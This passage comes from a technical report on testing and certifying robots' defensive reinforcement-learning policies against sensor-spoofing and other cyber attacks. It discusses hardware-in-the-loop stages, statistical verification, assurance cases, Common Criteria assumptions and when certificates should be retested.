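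| Hardware in the loop | The robot's computers and internal network as well, while a simulator supplies the sensor data and motion | Processor load; communication delays |
| Restrained robot | Motors and brakes as well, on a stand, on a tether or in a cage | Actuator limits; emergency stops |
| Closed range, false readings injected | The whole robot, moving freely over real ground | Effects of terrain, weather and load |
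| Closed range, false signals transmitted | The attack's path through the sensor as well | Whether the attack works, and which sensors it affects |

The assessor should run some of the same scenarios at every stage and explain any difference before moving on. For example, *A Mission-Centric Cyber-Resilience Benchmark for Silent-Watch Operation of Electrified Ground-Platform Power Architectures* (2026) models a vehicle's power system while an attacker falsifies its battery charge reading. It builds the model in two software packages and runs five scenarios in both, with exactly matching results. If the results change when real-time hardware is connected, the likely causes are communication timing, input and output delays, or the power electronics, not a mistake in translating the model.

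*QinetiQ displays synthetic cyber experimental rig* (Ebbutt) describes a hardware-in-the-loop rig built for the UK Ministry of Defence and shown in July 2025. The rig connects a physical copy of a standard military vehicle's electronics to a simulated vehicle. Testers launch representative cyber attacks on the components and watch what the simulated vehicle does. A rig like this would suit testing incident-response policies, because nobody gets hurt if the policy restarts the wrong component.

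Running real software can reveal a good deal even without physical robots. Nyberg and colleagues moved their agents from a simulator to a network of 37 virtual machines, where simulated employees triggered false alerts by sending emails and opening files. Against an attacker who took a direct path to a payroll server, a defender that did nothing lost an average of 2,883 points for damage and reduced availability. A learned agent trained with some false and missed alerts lost 5,812, and one trained without them lost 13,205. Against an attacker who explored more widely, the agent trained with alert errors lost 8,597 points, compared with 10,875 for doing nothing. Testing only against the second attacker would not have shown that this agent could make things worse.

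Nyberg and colleagues also describe several mishaps that could easily happen on a robot. Some commands failed because a queue was full, but the agent's records showed that they had succeeded. An early version of the isolation command also blocked alerts from the isolated machine, so the agent could no longer monitor it. At one point the attack software malfunctioned, and the researchers credited the defenders with its poor results until they compared the defenders with doing nothing. After that, they began each day by running the attacks against an undefended network to confirm that they worked, and robot testers could do the same.

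### Injected readings and transmitted signals

Testers can falsify a sensor reading in software or send a real signal to the sensor. Like the SpecGuard team, Tan and colleagues falsified the readings in software on their real drone. Dash and colleagues evaluated ARMOR only in simulation and left its transfer to hardware for other work.

Injection is inexpensive, and testers can repeat exactly the same five-metre shift at the same point of every flight, which makes it the better way to compare two policies. But it bypasses the satellite receiver. In a real attack, the false signal has to overpower the genuine one, and the receiver may briefly lose its position, report a jump in time or reject the false signal. Any of these might trigger the detector earlier than the injected shift did, or leave the policy without data that it had in simulation.

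Transmitting signals takes more equipment and preparation. *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (2026) describes a custom-built drone, a software-controlled radio and a program that generates false satellite signals. The researchers flew five scenarios ten times each: normal flight, satellite spoofing and three attacks on communications. They collected the data for attack detection, so the flights don't show how well a policy responds to attacks.

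A false satellite signal transmitted outdoors can mislead other aircraft and vehicles, and transmitting one without permission is generally illegal. Testers can instead work in a shielded room or feed the signal into the receiver through a cable. Using a cable bypasses the antenna, and neither method shows how far away an attacker could be. To certify a policy, the assessor could inject false readings in most trials and transmit signals in a few, mainly to check that the injected readings resemble what the sensor reports under a real attack.

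### A guarantee in simulation, followed by hardware tests

In August 2026, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, combined a statistical guarantee in simulation with tests on physical machines. Their method produces a neural network controller together with a region of starting states in which it has passed verification. It begins with a small region where a calculation on a simplified model shows that a conventional controller is safe, and then repeats four steps:

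1. **Train.** The software tries random changes to the network's parameters and moves towards those that score better on a set of scenarios. Each scenario combines a starting state with disturbances.
2. **Verify.** It draws new scenarios at random from the region. A scenario fails if the robot breaks a safety limit or scores below a promised minimum.
3. **Repair.** If any scenario fails, the software adds it to the training set and trains again.
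4. **Expand.** If none fails, the software enlarges the region in one direction and repeats the process. If it can't find a policy that passes there, it goes back to the last verified policy and tries another direction.

A policy passes if the researchers can be 99% confident that it fails in at most 1% of scenarios. That takes 459 runs without a failure. However, the software may verify many policies before it finishes, and Curcio and colleagues don't describe a correction for repeated attempts.

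They tested the method on a cart that balances a pole and on a quadrotor. The final region was 6.14 times as large as the starting one for the cart and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. The cart's region has four dimensions and the quadrotor's has 12, so if both figures are volumes, each region grew by an average of about 57% per dimension. In the enlarged regions, four policies trained by more common reinforcement learning methods failed in 7% to 20% of the cart scenarios and 15% to 54% of the quadrotor scenarios.

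The researchers then ran three controllers on the physical machines: the conventional controller, the new network, and a version of the network trained with noise in its observations and commands. With the cart starting 10 centimetres from its target, the noise-trained network settled after 58 control steps, just over a second. The network trained without noise took 770 steps, and the conventional controller took 953. On the real quadrotor, the noise-trained network followed its route most accurately, while the conventional controller was slower and failed when a powerful fan blew on the quadrotor.

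Before those flights, all three had performed about equally well in a detailed simulator supplied by the drone's manufacturer, so the simulator didn't predict the differences that appeared on the real drone. Quadrotor policies from the first stage of training, which had passed verification only in the small starting region, couldn't complete the route even in the detailed simulator, and one crashed. The route may have taken them outside that region, but a buyer who saw only the 1% figure could easily have expected them to finish.

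Curcio and colleagues tested their drone against noise and wind, but they didn't test a defensive policy. External motion-capture cameras supplied the drone's position, so the flights didn't depend on a satellite receiver that someone could spoof. An assessor could add false readings to the scenarios, but the guarantee would still apply only to the mix of attacks sampled in simulation. Curcio and colleagues list a closer link between statistical verification and real-world guarantees as future work.

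### Choosing a small number of physical trials

SpecGuard's 40 physical missions are too few to measure rare failures, and a manufacturer may not be able to afford many more. An assessor can learn more from 20 missions by using them to test how well the simulator predicts the robot's behavior. Each mission then provides several measurements, such as the time from attack to response, the largest distance from the route and the stopping distance, instead of a single pass or fail.

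An assessor can record the simulator's predictions before the trials. For each planned mission, the assessor runs the simulation 1,000 times and records the range that contains 95% of the results for one measurement. If the simulator is accurate and the missions are independent, about one in 20 real missions should produce a measurement outside its range. The chance of four or more doing so in 20 missions is less than 2%, so the assessor could treat that result as evidence that the simulator is wrong.

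This test can detect a large error with few missions. If half of all real missions fell outside the predicted ranges, a test of 20 missions would almost always detect the error. If a fifth did, the same test would detect it about 59% of the time. A successful test therefore doesn't prove that the simulator predicts rare failures correctly, but it makes the results of the thousands of simulated missions more credible.

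The assessor should concentrate on missions in conditions where the simulator is most likely to be wrong, such as top speed, full load, a low battery, a busy processor, attacks in quick succession and real transmitted signals. Repeating a few missions would show how much the robot's behavior varies under the same conditions. The assessor should also include missions in which the simulator predicts a violation, using a virtual wall or a foam obstacle in place of a real one. Without them, the trials might not reveal that a simulator wrongly predicts success everywhere.

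If the predictions are wrong, the manufacturer can correct the simulator, but the assessor then has to rerun the simulated trials and choose new physical missions. Repeating the old missions would mainly show that the manufacturer had adjusted the simulator to fit them.

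## Certifying the policy and certifying the robot it protects

A robot can still be easy to attack after its policy has passed every test described so far, because those tests cover only what the policy decides. The robot also needs an alarm to start the policy, software and motors to carry out its commands, and a configuration that matches the one the assessor tested. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) treat safety as a property of the whole robot system and point out that improving one layer doesn't guarantee it. Their survey doesn't cover cyber attacks, but the point probably applies even more strongly there, since an attacker can look for the weakest layer.

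### Four ways a certified policy can leave a robot unsafe

Most defensive policies do nothing until a detector raises an alarm, so a late alarm can be almost as bad as none. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) describes DeLorean, a forerunner of SpecGuard that also identifies the sensors under attack and reconstructs their data. In stealthy attacks that falsified only the satellite signal, the detector could take 15 to 18 seconds to detect the attack. A drone drifting at half a metre per second would be 7.5 to 9 metres off course by then. An assessor who switched the policy on by hand at the start of each attack would miss this delay.

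An attacker can also bypass the policy. Fraunhofer IPA (2026), a German research institute for manufacturing, tested a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, running firmware version 1.04, and found a critical Bluetooth flaw that let attackers take complete remote control of the robot. The institute says the flaw no longer exists. A defensive policy on board would probably not have stopped such an attack, because the attacker could presumably command the motors directly or switch the policy off, even if every sensor reading was correct. The institute also found that the robot's collisions can produce forces above 500 newtons, far beyond the pain thresholds in the relevant standard, so an attacker could have hurt someone.

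Fraunhofer IPA's benchmark has four cybersecurity modules, covering vulnerability management, secure lifecycle, network security and penetration resistance. Testing these can find flaws that trials of a defensive policy would miss. However, the published description of the modules doesn't mention measuring how the robot responds during an attack, so a manufacturer would need both kinds of test. Surve and colleagues set 39 attacks against 35 defences in a matrix and scored three humanoids, including the G1 EDU, at between 39.9% and 79.5%. An assessor could use the matrix to look for other routes around a policy, by marking which of the 39 attacks the policy is meant to counter and checking what protects the robot from the rest.

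A defensive action can conflict with something else the robot is doing. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a driverless taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian across a street because its software misjudged the situation and pulled over instead of staying still. Pulling over is normally the cautious choice, so an assessor who tested that manoeuvre on its own might well have approved it. An incident-response policy could similarly injure someone if it restarted an arm's controller while the arm was holding a heavy part above their hands.

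Researchers often leave such conflicts for others to resolve. Dash and colleagues assumed there were no obstacles in DeLorean's path, because a separate collision-avoidance component could deal with them. That is reasonable for research, but on a real drone the recovery controller might steer left while collision avoidance steers right. An assessor could list every defensive action and every function that might be running at the time, then test each pair, which would mean 60 pairs for six actions and ten functions.

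The robot may also have changed since the assessment. DeLorean flags a sensor when the error in a measured quantity exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set separately for each vehicle from 15 to 25 attack-free flights or drives. For position along one horizontal axis, the threshold was 3.4 metres on one drone and 5.5 metres on another. DeLorean also has to store enough past data to cover the slowest detection, which meant 15 seconds of data on the Tarot drone and 18.5 seconds on the Aion rover. If a software update slowed the Tarot's detector to 20 seconds, the stored data could already be false when the alarm came, and DeLorean would use them to reconstruct the drone's position. The recovery controller's test results would then no longer apply, even though the controller itself had not changed.

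### From the policy's success rate to the robot's

Suppose a detector notices 95% of attacks. For 95% of those, the diagnosis identifies the right sensor. The policy recovers the robot from 92% of the attacks that the other components have both detected and located correctly. The robot's overall recovery rate is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.83

A policy's own recovery rate can be misleading about how well the robot is protected. In a hypothetical example with 1,000 attacks, the detector misses 50, the diagnosis identifies the wrong sensor in about 48, and the policy fails in about 72 of the rest. The supplier could truthfully advertise a 92% recovery rate for the policy, while the customer's robot recovers from only 83% of attacks. Even a perfect policy would raise that figure only to 90%. Some of the 170 attacks from which the robot doesn't recover might do no harm.

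The calculation works only if each rate describes the attacks that reached that stage. An attack that the detector barely registers may also be unusually hard to locate, so an assessor can't take the three rates from separate studies. In simulation, DeLorean correctly diagnosed 95% of attacks on average, and Dash and colleagues report a recovery rate of 93%. Multiplying these figures would count wrong diagnoses twice, because recovery in the trials already depended on DeLorean's diagnosis. The researchers didn't measure the detector's accuracy in this study, so it isn't clear how many failed recoveries began with a missed or late alarm.

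The diagnosis matters because ignoring a good sensor is also dangerous. An earlier recovery method discarded the data from every sensor after an alarm. When Dash and colleagues tested this method by attacking two of a drone's five sensor types during take-off, the drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10 because it no longer had a working measurement of its height.

An attacker would also try to make the weakest stage worse. If an attacker found an attack that the detector noticed only half the time, and the other two rates stayed the same, the robot would recover from it 44% of the time. The overall rate also excludes attacks that bypass the sensors, such as the one Fraunhofer IPA found. The best evidence for a certificate is therefore trials on the complete robot, from the start of the attack to the final outcome, with results for each stage to show where failures begin.

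The number of false alarms grows with the size of the fleet. Suppose a policy intervenes without an attack once every 100 operating hours. A customer with one robot working ten hours a day would see this about every ten days. A fleet of 1,000 such robots works 10,000 hours a day and would have 100 unneeded interventions daily. If the fleet also faced one real attack a month, staff would see about 3,000 unneeded interventions for every attack and might reasonably switch the policy off.

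A rate of one per 100 hours may be optimistic. Dash and colleagues simulated 20 missions per method in a 15 km/h wind, and existing detectors raised false alarms in 15% to 20% of them. DeLorean's diagnosis filtered out most of these alarms but still started a needless recovery in 5% of missions, or one in 20. If each mission lasted five minutes, that would be one needless recovery per 100 minutes of flight in wind. The delay was small, about 1% of mission time.

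The example limits proposed earlier were fewer than one false activation per 1,000 hours, with a critical violation in fewer than one in 1,000 of those activations. At both limits, a fleet of 1,000 robots, each running ten hours a day, would have ten unneeded interventions a day and one critical violation every 100 days. A limit that seems strict for one robot may therefore be too lax for a large fleet, so the certificate should state the fleet size the assessor assumed.

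### Assurance cases

Engineers in other safety-critical fields use an assurance case to connect test results to a claim about a whole system. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) defines an assurance case as a structured, reasoned and auditable collection of arguments, supported by evidence, that a system meets requirements such as safety and security. The top-level claim might be that a delivery robot is acceptably safe in a particular warehouse. The writer divides this claim into smaller ones until a test, a proof or an inspection can support each, and records the assumptions behind each step.

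This structure makes some gaps easier to see. If the top claim is about the robot and all the evidence is about the policy, an assessor can point to the unsupported claims in between. But the format can't make a weak argument strong. The manufacturer usually writes the case and wants it to succeed, so the assessor should spend most of the review looking for reasons each claim might be false.

### AMLAS-RL and its delivery vehicle

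Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted an existing method for building assurance cases to reinforcement learning. The original method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), assumes a fixed set of training data, but a reinforcement learning agent produces its data by acting. They illustrate the new version, AMLAS-RL, with a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that must deliver goods while avoiding an obstacle and several unsafe zones. It has six stages:

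1. **Scoping.** The team describes the system and its surroundings, and decides which safety requirements the learned component must meet. The vehicle had to reach its destination with energy to spare in at least 60% of missions. It also had to spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and collide with the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.
2. **Requirements for the component.** The team translates the requirements into terms that its engineers can build and test. The learned controller had complete control of the vehicle, so the requirements stayed the same. The team flagged the limits on collisions and unsafe zones, because they can conflict with the goal of reaching the destination.
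3. **Data management.** The team writes a training plan and an internal test plan, and a separate verification team writes a plan that the developers don't see. This is the main change from AMLAS. If the data come from a simulator, the team must also consider how accurately it reproduces the real world and how much of the operating environment it covers.
4. **Learning.** The developers design the reward, train candidate policies and choose one using their internal tests. The chosen policy reached its destination in 60.2% of trials, just above the requirement.
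5. **Verification.** The separate team runs its own tests and, where possible, builds a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behavior to check against the requirements.
6. **Deployment.** The team tests the component as part of the full system and logs the sequences of events that lead to errors.

The hidden plan in stage 3 turned out to be useful. The verification team ran 500 trials with objects in random positions and 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

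| Measure | Requirement | Random positions | Starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general trials but failed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to stage 3, so their example never reached deployment.

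The statistics are too weak for a certificate. The general trials had 304 successes in 500, which supports a success rate of only about 57% at 95% confidence, not 60%. The limit on time in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the researchers compared it with an average, which could hide many missions that exceeded 20 steps. The model's formulas also seem to swap the codes for "collided" and "reached the goal". Read literally, one of them requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. This is almost certainly a slip, since the results make sense, but it shows why someone has to check an assurance case line by line.

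The example also has no attacker. For a defensive policy, stage 1 would need to include the threat model and a limit on false activations. The verification team's plan would include newly trained attackers, and stage 6 would test the policy with the real detector, including late and false alarms. AMLAS-RL would still cover only the learned component. It assumes the stage 1 requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for that to the whole-system safety case. Imrie and colleagues left a demonstration on a physical robot to future work.

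### A top-level argument for a defended robot

The sketch below is a proposal and doesn't follow an existing template. The top claim might be that a named robot stays below a stated rate of critical violations in stated operating conditions and against stated attackers. The manufacturer builds the robot, the integrator installs it for a particular job, and the operator runs it every day.

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | Assumption | Who must keep it true |
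|---|---|---|---|
| The detector raises the alarm in time | Trials with gradual and sudden attacks | Vibration, wind and radio conditions stay within the tested range | Operator |
| The diagnosis identifies the right sensors | Trials on each sensor and on pairs | Replacement sensors behave like the originals | Manufacturer |
| The policy keeps the robot within its limits | Simulated trials, adaptive attackers, physical missions | The robot runs the network file that the assessor tested | Manufacturer |
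| No defensive action conflicts with another function | Tests of each pair of action and function | The gripper, load and task are those in the risk assessment | Integrator |
| An attacker can't go around the policy | Penetration tests and code review | Maintenance ports stay locked and updates reach every robot | Operator |
| False activations cause few accidents | Long trials without an attack, forced false alarms | The fleet stays below the stated size | Operator |
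| A person can always stop the robot | Emergency-stop tests during defensive actions | The stop button is within reach of the work area | Integrator |

Making someone responsible for an assumption is fair only if they can tell when it stops being true. An operator can check that a port is locked, but probably can't measure radio interference in a warehouse. When the operator can't check an assumption, the manufacturer should build in a check, such as a warning when the satellite signal is noisier than in any of the trials.

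The assignments also show where the parties need to cooperate. An integrator who gives an arm a gripper that drops its load when power fails needs to know whether any defensive action cuts the power. Manufacturers may be reluctant to publish details that could help an attacker, but they could share them under a confidentiality agreement, as companies often do with other security documents.

### How Common Criteria handles assumptions

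Common Criteria, the international standard ISO/IEC 15408 for evaluating IT security, already requires this kind of openness about assumptions. According to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 15408-1:2023* (2023), an evaluation defines the product's boundary, configurations and operating environments. The manufacturer sets these out in a document called a Security Target. The outline in atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024) lists threats, organisational policies and assumptions separately. It also separates the product's security objectives from those for its surroundings, and requires a rationale for both.

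For a defended drone, the product might be the policy together with its detector and runtime limiter. One threat would be a false satellite signal. An assumption might be that nobody can open the drone's case between flights, and the matching objective for the surroundings would be for the operator to lock the drone away. A buyer who leaves drones in an open yard could see that the certificate doesn't apply to their drones.

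The evaluator normally takes such assumptions as given and doesn't check whether a particular customer meets them. A manufacturer could therefore make certification easier by assuming that difficult attacks won't happen. If the Security Target assumed that nobody would falsify more than one sensor, the certificate could be correct but of little use to a customer who expected an attacker to falsify several. Because Common Criteria evaluates IT security, it also wouldn't by itself limit how often a drone may hit something. Its method of stating assumptions is worth copying, but it would have to be combined with the safety trials.

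The European Union's version of the scheme also deals with change. The European Commission set it up in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which has separate articles on a certificate's content, period of validity, review and withdrawal. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), adds detail on keeping certificates up to date. In it, the Commission describes a major change as one to the product or its environment that may weaken the assurance in the certificate, and says such a change should require re-evaluation.

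Even an unchanged product can need reassessment if the threat environment changes, according to the text of the amendment on Europalov, a Norwegian website about European law. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. Changing the scope would suit robots well. For example, if someone published a strong attack on a drone's satellite receiver, the body could replace a certificate for indoor and outdoor flight with one for indoor flight only.

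### What a certificate should name

No existing scheme appears to prescribe the contents of a certificate for a defended robot. It should probably name at least the following:

- the policy's release number and a digital fingerprint of its network file, which changes if anyone alters a single parameter
- the detector, the diagnosis and any state reconstruction, with their versions and thresholds
- every sensor the policy uses, by model and position on the robot
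- the robot's hardware and firmware, and the version of any runtime limiter
- the threat model, including how many sensors an attacker may falsify at once and which attacks the assessor left out
- the operating conditions, the fleet size and the assumptions assigned to the integrator and operator
- the result for each scenario, with its limit and confidence level
- the expiry date and the changes that end the certificate sooner

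The number of sensor types under attack is easy to overlook and can greatly affect whether a recovery method works. When Dash and colleagues tested PID-Piper, one of the earlier methods, it completed every simulated mission with one sensor type under attack, 20% with two, and none with three or more. DeLorean completed every mission with up to three types under attack, 88% with four, and 82% with all five. A certificate for recovery from sensor attacks that didn't specify the number of sensor types could have covered either system.

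The robot can help enforce the certificate. At start-up, it could compare its software fingerprints with the certified ones and alert the operator if they differ. It probably shouldn't refuse to move every time they differ, because a robot that stops working after an urgent security update would give operators a reason to delay updates.

### Which changes should trigger retesting

The proposed list below is meant to match the amount of retesting to what the change could affect, because requiring the full assessment after every change would discourage useful repairs.

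| Change | What the assessor should repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained policy | All simulated trials, a new search for attackers, proofs about the network, and a few physical missions |
| New detector or changed threshold | Missed, late and false alarms, followed by trials of the complete robot |
| New sensor or supplier | Attacks on that sensor with real interference, attacks on pairs that include it, and the diagnosis |
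| Firmware update | Response times, emergency stops and a sample of the simulated trials; everything, if the results differ |
| New gripper, load or task | Tests for conflicts with defensive actions |
| Newly published attack within the threat model | That attack and variations on it, on the certified configuration |
| Newly published attack outside the threat model | Nothing to keep the existing certificate, but the manufacturer should warn customers and consider a wider assessment |
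| Better method of searching for attacks | The search for attackers |

The Unitree G1 shows how quickly new information can arrive. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026), which relays reporting by Tech Times, says a researcher disclosed further G1 flaws in August 2026. It also says that independent researchers had not documented a public patch for Bluetooth flaws disclosed in 2025. It isn't clear whether the Bluetooth flaws include the one that Fraunhofer IPA describes as resolved. A second-hand report shouldn't lead an assessor to withdraw a certificate, but it would be a good reason to retest the robot with its current firmware.

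*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) argues that one-time certificates are becoming obsolete because AI agents can find and exploit flaws so quickly. A certified product may become easy to attack even though the product hasn't changed. The paper cites an analysis of 3,549 pairs of vulnerabilities and exploits, in which the median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. Mayoral-Vilches wants assessors to test products against a regularly updated model of what attackers can do, and wants assessments reopened when the threat environment changes. The European Common Criteria scheme already allows assessments to be reopened for this reason, but only for products certified under it.

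Mayoral-Vilches would go further and make certification continuous, with an AI defender on the robot that keeps testing it and responding to attacks. In the paper's trials, an AI attacker achieved 79% of its objectives against an undefended G1 and 14% against a defended one. For a robotic lawn mower, the figures were 75% and 8%. These results need independent confirmation because they come from Mayoral-Vilches's own company, Alias Robotics, which has a commercial interest in such defenders. Mayoral-Vilches also acknowledges that the defender gives attackers another target.

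Testing can be continuous even if the policy is fixed. An assessor could keep running new attacks against a frozen copy of the certified policy and suspend the certificate if one succeeded.

When a security patch is urgent, the manufacturer must either install it at once, on a configuration that nobody has fully tested, or leave a known vulnerability open while the assessor works. Simulation can shorten the wait. One scenario with 2,995 missions of three minutes each takes about 150 hours of simulated time, or an hour and a half on 100 computers running at normal speed. Fifty scenarios would take about three days on the same computers. The assessor could agree in advance that a patch may go out after a shorter set of tests, under a provisional certificate that lapses unless the full trials follow within a month. Physical missions and searches for new attackers would take up most of that month.

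An expiry date is still useful because some changes go unnoticed. Sensors age, operators move robots to new sites, and a manufacturer may not hear about an attack that criminals keep secret. One or two years seems reasonable for a first certificate, although there is no evidence yet on how quickly these policies become outdated. The manufacturer should pay for someone to watch for new attacks during that time, and the assessor should decide which ones matter.

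### Whether to certify the policy separately

Certifying a policy on its own has good practical advantages. A specialist supplier might sell the same policy to ten robot manufacturers, and ten complete assessments would repeat a lot of work. Few assessors understand both reinforcement learning and something like the braking system of a tracked vehicle, so dividing the job could improve each part. Buyers could compare policies on the same tests. Industrial security already uses component certificates.

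Much of the evidence carries over between robots. An assessor could check once how the supplier trained the policy, whether the supplier protected the training system from tampering, and whether the network's outputs stay within fixed limits.

But how well a policy handles attacks depends heavily on the robot. SpecGuard's results depended on its state reconstruction as well as its policy, and DeLorean needed different settings on each vehicle. A heavier robot takes longer to stop, and a different detector may raise the alarm later. So the supplier's recovery rate might not hold on any of the ten manufacturers' robots.

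A separate certificate could also mislead buyers. Writing about the European CE mark, Mayoral-Vilches argues that a safety mark that no longer reflects a product's real security is worse than no mark, because it shifts the risk to customers who can't judge the product themselves. A customer who saw "certified attack recovery" on a robot's data sheet would probably assume that the robot had passed, even though the assessor had tested only one of its components on a different machine.

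Suppliers can get most of the benefits of separate certification without this risk. An assessor could examine the policy once and write a technical report for robot manufacturers, listing which results carry over and which tests each manufacturer must repeat. Customers would see a certificate only for the complete robot, with its own detector, sensors and firmware. This would cost more than certifying the policy alone, and small manufacturers would find the extra cost hardest to bear. The money would pay mainly for trials of the complete robot, which tests of the policy on another machine cannot replace.
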